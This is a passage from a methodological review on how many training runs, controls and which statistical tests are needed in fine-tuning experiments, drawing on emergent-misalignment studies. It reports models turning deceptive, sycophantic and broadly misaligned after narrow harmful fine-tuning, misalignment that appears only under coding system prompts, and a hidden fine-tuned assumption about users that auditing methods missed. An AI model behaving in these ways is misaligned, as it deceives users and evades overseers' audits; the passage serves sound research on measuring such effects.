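EMERGE, the benchmark from *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, covers more datasets with tighter controls but uses only one seed. Its developers fine-tuned eight open models on 13 harmful datasets, for a total of 104 treated runs, and trained a control for each run. The controls used the same prompts with benign answers, except those for insecure code, which used the original secure-code data.

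The researchers tested eight behaviours with 3,202 prompts, leaving out any prompt from the subject area of the fine-tune. For example, a model trained to give bad medical advice should give more of it, which would not be emergent misalignment. They report each change as a share of the gap between the starting model's rate and the worst possible rate, so 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible rate.

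| Behaviour | Harmful answers | Benign answers |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.429 | −0.114 |
| Hallucination | 0.254 | 0.029 |
| Discrimination | 0.236 | −0.007 |
| Sycophancy | 0.127 | 0.000 |
| Help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | 0.042 | −0.021 |
| Average of all eight | 0.233 | −0.023 |

The control average of −0.023 makes it very unlikely that the prompts, the domain or fine-tuning in general caused the rise. Benign training made the models less deceptive than they were at the start, which accounts for about a fifth of the deception gap between the two columns.

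This average is well replicated even though each combination of model and dataset has only one treated run. Even if reruns varied with a standard deviation of 0.2, which would be large on this scale, the difference between the averages of 104 treated and 104 control runs would have a standard error of only 0.2 × √(2/104), or about 0.03. The observed difference was 0.257.

Claims about a single combination lack this protection. The developers argue that training randomness cannot explain a difference between a treated run and its control because both used the same seed. According to an appendix, however, the two runs differ in their answers and in the adapter's seed. The argument would fail even with identical seeds, because a shared seed cancels little noise once the training data differ. The developers also acknowledge that their confidence intervals leave out variation between seeds, a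 caveat they would not need if the design had removed that variation.

The omission matters for their ranking of the models. Qwen3-8B has an average shift of 0.236 (95 per cent interval 0.231 to 0.241) and Gemma-3-12B one of 0.220 (0.213 to 0.225). These intervals do not overlap, but they come from resampling the test prompts and so leave out variation between training runs. The control runs give a rough idea of that variation, with a standard deviation of 0.063, though this includes real differences between models and datasets as well as noise. If treated runs varied by that much, the difference between two 13-run averages would have a standard error of about 0.025, larger than the 0.016 gap between the two models. Treated runs may vary more than controls, as the Llama-2 models with flipped labels did.

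The broad order of the models is more reliable. Each dataset produces its own ranking from separate runs, and the average pairwise correlation between these rankings was 0.80. Ministral-3-14B, at 0.565, and Qwen3.8-27B, at 0.001, are also too far from the middle group for ordinary noise to move them into it.

The secure-code control failed for Ministral, which shifted by 0.275 after training on it, whereas no other control exceeded 0.090. Secure code is the only control with different prompts, and the developers suspect that training on code in general changed this model. Ministral also lost more capability across the benchmark than any other model, and a single failed run could have the same result. Without reruns of that control, we can't tell which explanation is right. Someone who compared Ministral's insecure-code run only with its base model might have blamed the insecure code for harm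 that secure code can also cause.

On the eight original questions, fine-tuning on insecure code produced an average misalignment rate of 0.00 across EMERGE's eight models, none of which has more than about 70 billion parameters. This fits Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that the effect was consistent only above 200 billion. Small size doesn't protect models in general, though, since fine-tuning on harmful advice misaligned models well below that threshold in both studies.

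### What benign fine-tuning does by itself

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) compared base, secure-code and insecure-code versions of four large models. GPT-4o scored 30 answers to each of the eight original questions for alignment and coherence, each from 0 to 100.

| Model | Alignment: base / secure / insecure | Coherence: base / secure / insecure |
|---|---|---|
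| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 / 93.6 / 41.9 | 99.2 / 95.5 / 80.1 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 / 95.7 / 67.7 | 99.5 / 98.4 / 95.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 / 82.1 / 61.0 | 98.8 / 45.6 / 51.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 / 83.5 / 53.5 | 96.7 / 76.7 / 42.5 |

For the two GPT models, the controls were at least as aligned as the base model. For Qwen3-235B, training on secure code accounts for 11 of the 32 points lost, so comparing only with the base model would have overstated the effect of the insecure answers by about half.

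Each condition had one training run, and the published standard errors cover only variation among answers. The four models can still serve as replicates for testing a general claim. The insecure runs scored below the secure runs by 51.7, 28.0, 21.1 and 30.0 points, an average of 32.7 with a 95 per cent interval from about 12 to 54. These results support an average effect in large models like these. They don't show that GPT-4.1 is more susceptible than GPT-4o, because a rerun of either could have produced a different score.

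Costa and Vicente mainly set out to test persona-model collapse, their hypothesis that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to represent different characters. They had each model play 100 characters and answer a 30-item moral questionnaire ten times as each one. A measure of how consistently a model answered as the same character fell on average by 75 per cent after insecure-code training and by 60 per cent after secure-code training. Most of the apparent collapse was therefore a side effect of fine-tuning on code. The drop was larger after insecure-code training in all four models, by 11 to 26 percentage points.

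Their evidence from inside the model is weaker. In Qwen3-235B, they measured how many independent directions the activations for 1,000 characters occupied. In the last layer, that number fell by about 7 percentage points more after fine-tuning on insecure code than on secure code, but averaged over all 94 layers the difference was only 0.5 points. They computed their interval by resampling the characters while keeping the same three models, so it doesn't include variation between training runs. A second secure fine-tune might differ from the first by as much as the insecure one did.

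### Incoherence, lost capability and answer length

Fine-tuning can make a model less capable without making it misaligned. A test for hallucination or deception may count a wrong answer as misbehaviour when the model has only forgotten a fact, and a rambling answer may get a low alignment score. Most studies therefore count an answer as misaligned only if a judge, usually another language model, scores it below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

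This filter can also introduce bias. If fine-tuning makes many answers incoherent, the misalignment rate covers only the coherent ones, which may not be typical. In EMERGE, the share of coherent answers from Qwen3-8B fell by 26.5 percentage points. The developers recalculated every shift using only the prompts to which both the original and the fine-tuned model gave usable answers, and the results hardly changed. This rules out a mismatch between the two sets of prompts as the cause of the shifts, but the discarded answers might still have changed the results.

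Control runs also help separate misalignment from lost capability, because they should lose capability in similar ways to the treated runs. Across EMERGE's matched pairs, the treated runs lost 1.4 points on general capability tests while the controls gained 0.1. For the four behaviours that depend on a correct answer, the correlation between a model's shift and its change in capability was never stronger than −0.27. Lost capability therefore explains little of the average effect, though it could explain more for Ministral, which lost 6.7 points. In Costa and Vicente's data, Qwen3-235B was less coherent after training on secure code than after training on insecure code, but it was still better aligned, so incoherence cannot explain that gap.

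However, a benign control may be too ordinary for a fair comparison. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on two harmless but odd datasets, one of unpopular aesthetic preferences and one with scatological themes. Of the coherent answers, 5.9 and 4.5 per cent respectively counted as misaligned. So a rate of a few per cent after harmful training is weak evidence unless the control data are about as unusual as the harmful data. The rate also depends on the scoring method, ranging from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent when Gupta and colleagues rescored one set of answers with different judges and cut-off rules.

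Matching the prompts doesn't ensure that the answers match in length. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples removed the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back, seemingly because the model had become immune. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and after Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, training on risky advice could misalign the model again. They tested only one model, but the result shows how a difference in style can be mistaken for a lasting change in values.

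DeepSeek-V3.1 shows how much results can depend on the training recipe and the scoring. It had the largest effect in Schreiber and Goldstein's study, which trained for 43 steps of 128 examples each and left completions labelled as code out of the alignment averages. Costa and Vicente used batches of four examples, and their fine-tuned versions answered most questions with code. They could score only 18 of the insecure model's 240 answers. Coherence fell from 96 to 28 even after fine-tuning on secure code, so they excluded DeepSeek-V3.1 from their main analysis.

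In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on mixtures of insecure code and examples of a helpful and harmless assistant. The model appeared aligned under the standard test at every proportion of insecure code, but became misaligned when a system prompt mentioned coding. The prompt alone may have caused some of that misalignment, since in Schreiber and Goldstein's tests a version trained only on secure code gave misaligned completions 60 to 64 per cent of the time under code-related system prompts. Misalignment under the coding prompt rose with the proportion of insecure code, which is better evidence that the insecure data had an effect.

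## How many runs are needed and how to analyse them

Most of the studies of emergent misalignment scored hundreds or thousands of answers from only one or two runs of each training recipe. Extra runs cost much more than extra answers, so a researcher with a fixed budget needs to know how much precision each adds.

### Where the error comes from

Suppose a researcher trains k runs in each arm and puts the same q prompts to every run, with one answer per prompt. The estimated effect is the average of the treated runs minus the average of the control runs. Its variance is

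Var(effect) = 2σ_run²/k + σ_effect²/q + 2σ_rest²/(kq)

σ_run is the standard deviation among reruns of one recipe, and σ_effect measures how much the intervention's effect varies from prompt to prompt. σ_rest covers all other variation, mainly randomness in sampled answers and differences in how particular runs respond to particular prompts. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) gives an equivalent formula for psychology experiments in which each participant works under one condition and all participants see the same stimuli. Runs correspond to participants and prompts to stimuli.

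The table gives the standard error of the effect for an invented behaviour with σ_run = 3, σ_effect = 20 and σ_rest = 30, all in percentage points.

| Runs per arm | 100 prompts | 400 prompts | 1,600 prompts | Unlimited prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

With two runs per arm, quadrupling the prompts from 400 to 1,600 reduces the standard error only from 3.5 to 3.1, and no number of prompts can bring it below 3.0. Keeping 400 prompts but training eight runs per arm reduces it to 2.0. Either change produces 3,200 answers per arm. With 400 prompts, even an unlimited number of runs would leave a standard error of 1.0, because the effect varies among prompts.

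Testing noise can be larger than the noise between training runs. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), three training runs of one method had a spread of 0.3 points. Rescoring unchanged models with new sampling seeds gave standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.8 points on a test of 83 mathematics problems and 0.7 to 1.2 points on tests of 30 problems, even though every score averaged 32 answers per problem. Better testing would help that study at least as much as more training runs.

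Only separately trained models count towards k. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats the checkpoints of one run as repeated measurements of that run, and *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) does the same with repeated tests of one set of models. Similarly, only distinct prompts count towards q. Nadaf found that 195 items in one test set came from 75 distinct prompts, so q was 75.

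### Shared prompts and mixed models

Some prompts get bad answers from almost any model. If both arms answer the same prompts, this difficulty affects both averages equally and cancels when the averages are compared, so the formula has no term for it. Suppose that, in the invented example, difficulty has a standard deviation of 26 points across prompts. With eight runs per arm, giving each arm its own 400 prompts would then raise the standard error from 2.0 to 2.6.

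*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows how much pairing and averaging help when comparing existing models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Two models that solve about half of the problems must differ by about 11 points to be significantly different if the test doesn't pair their results by problem. Pairing the results lowers the threshold to 8 points, and also averaging many answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

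Those thresholds apply to two particular models, not to two recipes. As Wang points out, sampling affects each question separately, whereas a training seed can shift the answers to many questions together, so σ_run² is divided by the number of runs, not the number of prompts. When Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed, significant differences were more common than expected by chance on the NQ benchmark and less common on HellaSwag.

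The variation in the effect across prompts does not cancel. An intervention may worsen answers to medical questions but not other answers, so a different sample of prompts would give a different average effect. Researchers must keep σ_effect²/q if their claim is about requests in general, but can drop it if the claim covers only the prompts in the test, such as a fixed list of forbidden requests.

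For the narrower claim, if every run has answered every prompt, it is enough to average each run's answers and compare the run averages with a t-test. Researchers need a mixed model, which estimates several sources of variation at once, if they want to generalise to new prompts or if the number of usable answers differs a lot between runs. For this design Judd and colleagues specify

answer = mean + arm + run + prompt + (prompt × arm) + remainder

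The statistical model includes a fixed effect for arm and treats runs, prompts and prompt-by-arm differences as random draws from larger populations. In lme4, an R package, the formula is `y ~ arm + (1 | run) + (arm | prompt)`. Every run needs its own label, or the software will treat run 1 of the treated arm and run 1 of the control arm as the same trained model.

Judd and colleagues warn that analysts often treat shared stimuli as if each participant had a separate set, which can produce many false positives. Choosing the wrong unit is just as harmful. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) includes similar code in which the unit is a session, or one independently started conversation with a model. That suits research on an existing model, but a thousand sessions with one fine-tuned model still measure only one fine-tuning run.

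A mixed model also can't make up for a small number of units. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) analyses three models' ratings of language learners' replies, made with four prompts. The estimated variance in how severely the models rated was 0.077, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.020 to 4.136. When each model rated the replies again, its ratings were close to its earlier ones (median agreement 0.93 out of 1). But the largest source of error was disagreement between models about which replies were better, which repeated ratings by one model cannot reveal.

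### Runs per arm

With n runs per arm and run-to-run noise of σ, the standard error of the difference is σ√(2/n), provided that the test is large enough for other errors to be small. To find an effect of size Δ reliably, Kirouane and Petrocheilos use the standard formula

n ≥ 2[(1.96 + 1.28)σ/Δ]²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5 per cent limit on false positives, and the 1.28 gives a 90 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. The effect must therefore be at least 3.24 standard errors, the sum of the two.

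The three Greek fine-tunes that differed only in their seed had a standard deviation of 4.4 points. For the largest effect the researchers had wanted to interpret, 6.3 points, the formula gives 2 × (3.24 × 4.4/6.3)² = 10.2, or 11 runs per arm. For an effect of 3.2 points it gives 39.7, or 40 runs per arm, because the effect size is squared and halving it quadruples the number of runs. The researchers could not do enough runs for either effect. The formula assumes that σ is known. A t-test has to estimate σ, so it needs 12 runs per arm instead of 11 for the 6.3-point effect.

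A more serious problem is that 4.4 is a poor estimate of the true standard deviation. The next table shows the range of true values compatible with an observed 4.4, and how many runs would then be needed to detect an effect of 6.3 points. It assumes that run scores follow a bell curve.

| Runs behind the estimate | 95% interval for σ | Runs per arm needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 to 27.7 | 3 to about 400 |
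| 5 | 2.6 to 12.6 | 4 to 85 |
| 10 | 3.0 to 8.0 | 5 to 35 |
| 20 | 3.3 to 6.4 | 6 to 22 |

Three reruns can show that single-run comparisons are unsafe, but they are not enough to plan an experiment. If several recipes have similar noise, pooling the spread within each of them gives a better estimate of that noise without further training. Researchers also have to fix the number of runs before they look at the effect, because adding runs until the result becomes significant raises the false positive rate far above 5 per cent.

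### The multi-bootstrap

A t-test on run averages ignores the error from the choice of prompts, and a mixed model assumes its random terms follow bell curves. Sellam and colleagues developed the multi-bootstrap to avoid both problems. An ordinary bootstrap estimates the error of an average by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data with replacement, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. The multi-bootstrap resamples both the seeds and the test items each time, then recalculates the effect. The spread of these effects over, say, 1,000 repetitions estimates the combined error from seeds and test items.

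The procedure draws seeds differently depending on the design. In a paired design, where each treated model and its control share a pretrained copy, it draws one set of seeds and uses it for both arms. In an unpaired design, it draws seeds separately for each arm but still uses the same test items for both. If the comparison is with a single fixed model, it resamples only the other arm's seeds, so the result does not account for how much the fixed model might have varied.

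Sellam and colleagues applied this to gender bias in BERT. They measured the correlation, across 60 occupations, between a model's assumptions about a worker's gender and the real gender balance. They then trained each of their 25 copies of BERT further on text with male and female pronouns swapped. The correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 before this further training and from 0.0 to 0.4 after it. Those ranges overlap, but when each copy was compared with itself before and after, the correlation fell by an average of 0.162 (p = 0.001).

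They also trained 25 new models on the swapped text from the start and compared them, unpaired, with the 25 treated copies.

| What the bootstrap resampled | Difference in correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds and occupations | −0.064 | 0.132 |
| Seeds only | −0.070 | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | −0.067 | 0.053 |

Resampling only seeds would have shown a clear benefit from training on swapped text throughout. That conclusion would hold for these 60 occupations, but the evidence that it extends to others is weak.

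The method needs a reasonable number of seeds. With the three Greek scores of 68.7, 76.2 and 76.4, resampling only the seeds gives a 95 per cent interval of 68.7 to 76.4 for the recipe's average. The interval stops at the lowest score because one draw in 27 (3.7 per cent) consists of that score three times, and a 95 per cent interval leaves out only 2.5 per cent of draws at the bottom. A t-interval runs from 62.9 to 84.7, which better reflects the uncertainty from having only three runs.

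### Testing thousands of latents

The same logic applies to a latent in a sparse dictionary. Each run gives one number per latent, such as its average activation on a fixed set of texts, and the test compares these numbers between the treated and control runs.

The numbers are comparable only if the latent means the same thing in every run, which is a reason to use one dictionary for all runs. Separately trained models can do the same job with different parts. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, trained a small language model from scratch with six seeds. All six models learned to recall a code word from earlier in the text, but each used different attention heads, the components that move information between positions. In one model, removing four heads cut accuracy from about 96 to 20 per cent, while removing four others from the same layer had no effect. Testing those four head positions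 across all six models could miss a mechanism that every model had. Xu found the relevant heads in each model by measuring how much each head's output varied across texts during training. Researchers can use a similar measure, instead of position, to match parts across runs before testing them. Fine-tunes of one base model probably have more in common than these six models did.

Multiple testing is the other difficulty. If fine-tuning changed nothing, testing 10,000 latents at the 5 per cent level would still produce about 500 false positives. Of the two main corrections, Holm's method limits the chance of even one false positive. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stops at the first p-value above its threshold, and counts only the earlier ones as significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false positives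 among the significant results, here to 5 per cent. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank i at which the p-value is no more than 0.05 × i/m, and counts every result up to that rank as significant.

*Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) shows how noise among runs can affect whether a difference remains significant after correction for multiple tests. The study tests how well the internal states of small models predict human brain responses to language. On one dataset, models trained on stories scored 0.057 higher than models with random weights and 0.053 higher than models trained on code. The differences are almost equal, but the interval for the random-weight comparison was five times as wide (0.022 to 0.092, against 0.046 to 0.060). After Holm's correction for twelve tests, the p-value for that comparison rose from 0.018 to 0.145, while the p-value for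 the comparison with code stayed below one in a million.

Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, tested six models pretrained on large collections of brain-wave recordings. On each of five benchmarks, they fine-tuned each model from its pretrained weights and from random weights, using five seeds, and took the difference in score as the gain from pretraining. The average gain was positive in 23 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark. The 95 per cent interval excluded zero in only nine (seven gains and two losses), and five combinations remained significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. A single seed could reverse the sign of the result, as with one model that showed a loss of 0.060 on one seed but an average gain of 0.059 over all five.

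The results suggest that pretraining tends to help, so it would be wrong to conclude that it helped in at most five cases. If gains and losses were equally likely and the 30 combinations were independent, 23 or more gains would occur about three times in a thousand. The combinations share models and datasets, so the evidence is weaker than it would be if they were independent. The corrected list shows only which particular combinations Jeon and colleagues can name with confidence.

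With few runs, the smallest p-value a permutation test can produce may be too large to survive correction across thousands of latents. Eight treated and eight control runs can be divided into two groups in 12,870 ways, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/12,870, or 0.00016. With 10,000 latents, Holm's method requires at least one p-value of 0.000005 or less to find any effect at the 5% level. Benjamini–Hochberg could find effects at that level only if at least 32 latents completely separated the treated runs from the controls. A t-test can give smaller p-values, but only by assuming that the data follow a normal distribution far into the tails, which 16 runs cannot confirm.

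Splitting the runs avoids most of this problem. The researcher searches all the latents in four treated and four control runs, records the few most promising ones and the direction in which each should change, and tests only those in four new runs of each kind. With the direction fixed in advance, the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, which is low enough to test up to three latents with a correction for multiple testing. Testing the old runs on new prompts would not be a substitute, because those runs would still carry any accidents of training.

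Searching and reporting on the same data also inflates the reported effect. Jeon and colleagues measured this when looking for each model's most informative layer. Choosing the layer by its score on the test data raised the reported peak by 0.034 on average, and by 0.191 in the worst case, compared with choosing it on separate data.

### "No significant change" and "no change"

Kirouane and Petrocheilos report a 0.5-point difference between training on selected examples and training on randomly chosen ones, under the heading "Data selection does nothing". If each score came from a single run with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, that difference has a standard error of 6.2. The data would then be compatible with selection raising the score by 12 points or lowering it by 11. Withdrawing the claim that selection helps was right, but the comparison doesn't show that selection has no effect.

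Schwarz distinguishes two kinds of non-significant result in ecology. Either the whole confidence interval lies close to zero, so any effect must be too small to matter, or the interval is so wide that the result is inconclusive. Readers can tell the two apart only by the width of the interval, which a report that gives just "p > 0.05" leaves out.

To support a claim of no change, researchers choose an equivalence margin δ before training, which is the largest effect they are willing to ignore. They may then claim that the effect is smaller than δ if its 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely between −δ and δ. The interval is 90 per cent rather than 95 because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests at the 5 per cent level, one against −δ and one against δ. According to Schwarz, the hardest part of planning a study is deciding which effects matter. Researchers can't make that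 decision using statistics. For example, a 2-point rise in compliance with requests for weapons may matter even if a 2-point fall in accuracy does not.

Showing equivalence takes about as many runs as detecting an effect the size of the margin. If the true effect is zero, a 90 per cent chance of success requires

n ≥ 2[(1.645 + 1.645)σ/δ]²

At σ = 4.4, showing that selection changes the score by less than 6.3 points in either direction takes 11 runs per arm, and lowering that margin to 3.2 points takes 41. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had predicted that selection would gain more than 2 points. Showing that the change is smaller than 2 points would take about 105 runs per arm.

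### A plan for 16 runs

Suppose the company with the customer-service dialogues can run 16 fine-tunes and wants to know whether the warm tone affects the assistant's accuracy. If the run-to-run standard deviation is 4.4 points, eight runs on the warm dialogues and eight on the originals give a standard error of 2.2 points for the difference in mean accuracy. Twelve and four would give 2.5, so an equal split is better unless one recipe is known to be noisier. Adding two more controls and training four runs of each recipe would help distinguish between more explanations, but the company could then reliably detect only effects of about 11 points or more in each comparison.

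Before training, the company writes down its main measure, the equivalence margin and the rule that failed runs stay in the analysis. All 16 models answer the same 1,000 questions on the same type of graphics processor. The main analysis is a t-test on the 16 run averages. If the effect varies among questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, generalising to new questions raises the standard error to only 2.3 points, so there is little reason to write more questions.

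Using the same eight seeds in both arms does no harm, but a paired analysis has fewer degrees of freedom, so it has more power than an unpaired one only if runs with the same seed have a correlation above about 0.16. A shared seed usually cancels little noise once the data differ, so the company plans an unpaired test. To find internal changes, it searches the latents in the first four runs of each arm, then tests at most three of them in the other eight runs. The accuracy test can use all 16 runs because the company chose that measure in advance.

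| Question | What 8 treated and 8 control runs can show |
|---|---|
| Does the tone change accuracy? | 90% chance of detecting 7.7 points, 76% for 6.3, 27% for 3.2 |
| Is any change negligible? | 90% chance of success only with a margin of 7.6 points or more |
| What does fine-tuning of any kind do? | The control average against the base model, to within 3.7 points |
| Does the tone change the length of the reasoning? | 90% chance of detecting 18 words, if runs vary as the Greek ones did |
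| Does the tone raise the failure rate from 10% to 40%? | About a 10% chance of a significant result |

The plan therefore suits large effects on accuracy and steadier properties such as reasoning length. An accuracy effect of 3 points would usually go undetected. If it did reach significance, the estimate would be too high, because only estimates above about 4.7 points normally pass the test. The 16 runs would also improve the noise estimate. If the observed standard deviation were again 4.4 points, its confidence interval would narrow to 3.2–6.9 points, which is precise enough to plan a second experiment.

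Comparisons are weakest for rare failures. With eight runs per arm, about one control run and three treated runs would be expected to fail, and chance could easily produce a gap that large. Even if no control run failed, five of the eight treated runs would have to fail for the difference to be significant.

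## When the training run cannot be repeated

A company may train its largest model only once, and outsiders who study a released model usually cannot retrain it. They are in nearly the same position as an ecologist trying to estimate the effect of one power plant on one river. Several methods can partly replace the missing reruns, but each depends on an assumption, and some are much easier to defend than others.

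### One checkpoint per stage

Tulu 3 is a family of openly released models built from Llama-3.1-8B through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check. The developers published one checkpoint for each of the first two stages and two for the last, one trained with GRPO and one with an older algorithm, PPO. Chen and colleagues used the base model's sparse autoencoders to build co-activation graphs for all of them.

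| Models compared | Edge similarity (J) | Displacement (D) | Edges replaced, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base and SFT | 0.669 | 0.331 | about 1,980 |
| SFT and DPO | 0.796 | 0.204 | about 1,140 |
| DPO and RLVR with PPO | 0.958 | 0.042 | about 210 |
| DPO and RLVR with GRPO | 0.906 | 0.094 | about 490 |
| The two RLVR models | 0.903 | 0.097 | about 510 |

Most of the change came before RLVR. Five of the base model's 32 most heavily connected latents had dropped out of the top 32 after SFT, eight after DPO and nine after GRPO.

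The distance between the two RLVR models is the only measure of run-to-run noise, and it is a poor one because the runs, though they started from the same DPO model, used different algorithms and settings that also affect the distance. With two runs, a rank test cannot give a p-value below 1/3, and it would give 1/3 only if the DPO model were farther from both runs than they are from each other. The DPO model is closer to both, so the comparison detects no effect of RLVR. The PPO model's displacement of 0.042 is also hardly larger than the 0.037 that a change of graphics processor produced in the graph of an unchanged Qwen model.

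The SFT stage moved the graph more than three times as far as the yardstick, and DPO about twice as far. But the yardstick comes from a different recipe, and the Qwen reruns showed how much noise can vary between recipes. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the Tulu 3 results only as a consistency check on their rerun experiments, in which SFT also moved the graph more than DPO did. The results show where most of the change occurred in this one series of checkpoints, but not whether a second run of the pipeline would divide the change in the same way or whether the training objective mattered more than the amount of data.

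### Two releases behind an API

Outsiders often have even less to work with, because many companies offer their models only through an API, which returns answers but gives no access to weights or activations. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the stable release and a later preview, using only their answers. Both versions answered 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots. In one method, a language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, and the researchers grouped similar differences into hypotheses such as "the preview uses more tables". A second method passed the answers through a separate model with a sparse autoencoder and looked for latents that were active more often on one version's answers.

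Using both methods, Kempf and colleagues found that the preview used more tables, and they confirmed this by counting. The share of answers with a table rose from 0.7 to 13.9 per cent, and the share with LaTeX equations rose from 5.2 to 11.1 per cent. Even if each rate came from only 500 answers, the standard error of either difference would be below 2 percentage points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the increases. The researchers also tested their hypotheses on 500 new prompts, which guards against patterns found only in the first 1,000.

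These results are good evidence that the two versions behave differently on everyday prompts, but they are almost no evidence of why. Google may have changed the training data, the reward or the starting checkpoint, and some of the difference may be run-to-run noise. Only Google could rerun either training recipe to find out.

API comparisons can also miss a change that matters. Kempf and colleagues tried both methods on a version of Gemma 2 9B that had been fine-tuned to assume its user was a woman. Neither method detected the assumption, which the model never stated in its responses to the WildChat prompts. They did detect shorter, less detailed answers and occasional breakdowns, which were real side effects of the fine-tuning. An auditor with no control run could easily have mistaken these side effects for the purpose of the fine-tuning.

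### Noise from the last checkpoints

Instrument noise can still be measured, because anyone can evaluate a released model twice. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) reports a test that used a model's sampled answers to sort training problems by difficulty. With 32 samples, models trained with different seeds disagreed by 0.249 (again measured as 1 − J), while two evaluations of the same model disagreed by 0.202, about 81 per cent as much. Increasing the number of samples to 128 reduced the instrument noise, and the figures fell to 0.166 and 0.123, but the gap between them, which reflects the contribution of training, hardly changed.

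Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that the variation between their Greek fine-tunes was roughly twice the error from the choice of test questions. When reruns are not possible, researchers can estimate this variation from the checkpoints that developers save near the end of a run, which requires no extra training.

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, tested this substitute on models with one billion parameters. They pretrained ten models that differed in their starting weights and ten that differed in data order. For each benchmark, they compared the spread among final scores across seeds with the spread among the last checkpoints of a run:

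checkpoint noise = (standard deviation of the last n scores) / (average of the last n scores)

Across benchmarks, checkpoint noise correlated with the noise from starting weights (R² = 0.82) and from data order (R² = 0.86). It also correlated with the fluctuations along the whole run (R² = 0.95), but the seed does not change in that comparison, so it cannot support using checkpoint noise in place of seed noise.

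An R² of 0.82 means that benchmarks whose scores fluctuate more between late checkpoints also tend to vary more between seeds. It doesn't show that the two kinds of noise are equally large, since R² would be 1 even if seed noise were always exactly three times checkpoint noise. A researcher who wants an error bar for a large model therefore needs the ratio of seed noise to checkpoint noise. One option is to measure this ratio on smaller models that can be retrained and assume it holds for the large one.

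The number of checkpoints also affects how reliably their scores measure noise. Heineman and colleagues drew random sets of 20 from the last 30 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model. For 34 of 39 benchmarks, the standard deviation of a set's scores was nearly always within 20 per cent of the value for all 30. This result overstates how reliable 20 checkpoints are, because each set contained two thirds of the scores it was compared with. The standard deviation of 20 independent scores from a normal distribution would be within 20 per cent of the true value only about 78 per cent of the time.

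The evidence for using late checkpoints comes from pretraining, and the method is harder to apply to fine-tuning. A fine-tune of 29 steps has no long final stretch to sample from. If its learning rate falls close to zero, the last few checkpoints will be almost identical even if the result depends heavily on the seed. Late checkpoints also share whatever went wrong earlier in their run. The Greek fine-tune that failed scored about 69, while the other two runs scored 76. Its last checkpoints would probably all have scored close to 69, so their spread would not have revealed how different the other results were. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) takes the safer approach of reporting results for separate training seeds and for points along one run under different headings and never pooling them.

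### Comparing doses

Ecologists have a design for places where they cannot find a good control site. *Monitoring fisheries resources at offshore wind farms* (Methratta, 2020) argues that the open sea is such a place, because sites that resemble a wind farm are usually too close to be unaffected or different in some other way. Of 32 studies of fish at wind farms, 12 used before-after-control-impact (BACI) designs and 12 compared the farm with a control site only after construction. In several studies, the control sites had changed for unexplained reasons.

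Methratta recommends a before-after-gradient design, which samples at many distances from the turbines before and after construction. Points closer to the turbines are treated as receiving a higher dose. In one such study, researchers placed underwater microphones between 2.5 and 21.2 km from a site where builders were driving piles into the seabed. Harbour porpoises near the site fell silent. The silence was shorter at greater distances, and at 21.2 km the researchers detected no effect. A local accident could explain a change at one location, but it would be less likely to produce an effect that declines steadily with distance.

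Instead of relying on the assumption about the control site, the design assumes that nothing else affecting the outcome changes with distance from the turbines. If the water also gets deeper farther from the turbines, depth could produce a similar pattern. Measurements taken before construction help by showing how the sites already differed, but the ecologist can take them only if the turbine locations are known early enough.

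In fine-tuning, the easiest dose to vary is the number of training steps, because one run with saved checkpoints provides many doses. But any kind of fine-tuning has a larger effect with more steps, so a steady increase could come from fine-tuning in general rather than from the intervention. A flat result, such as the DPO displacement that hardly grew between 12 and 60 steps, is also hard to interpret. The share of intervention data is a better dose because it can vary while the total number of steps stays fixed. The developer replaces, say, 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of the neutral examples with examples that contain the intervention. Dubiński and colleagues varied the share of insecure code and found that misalignment under a coding prompt rose with it.

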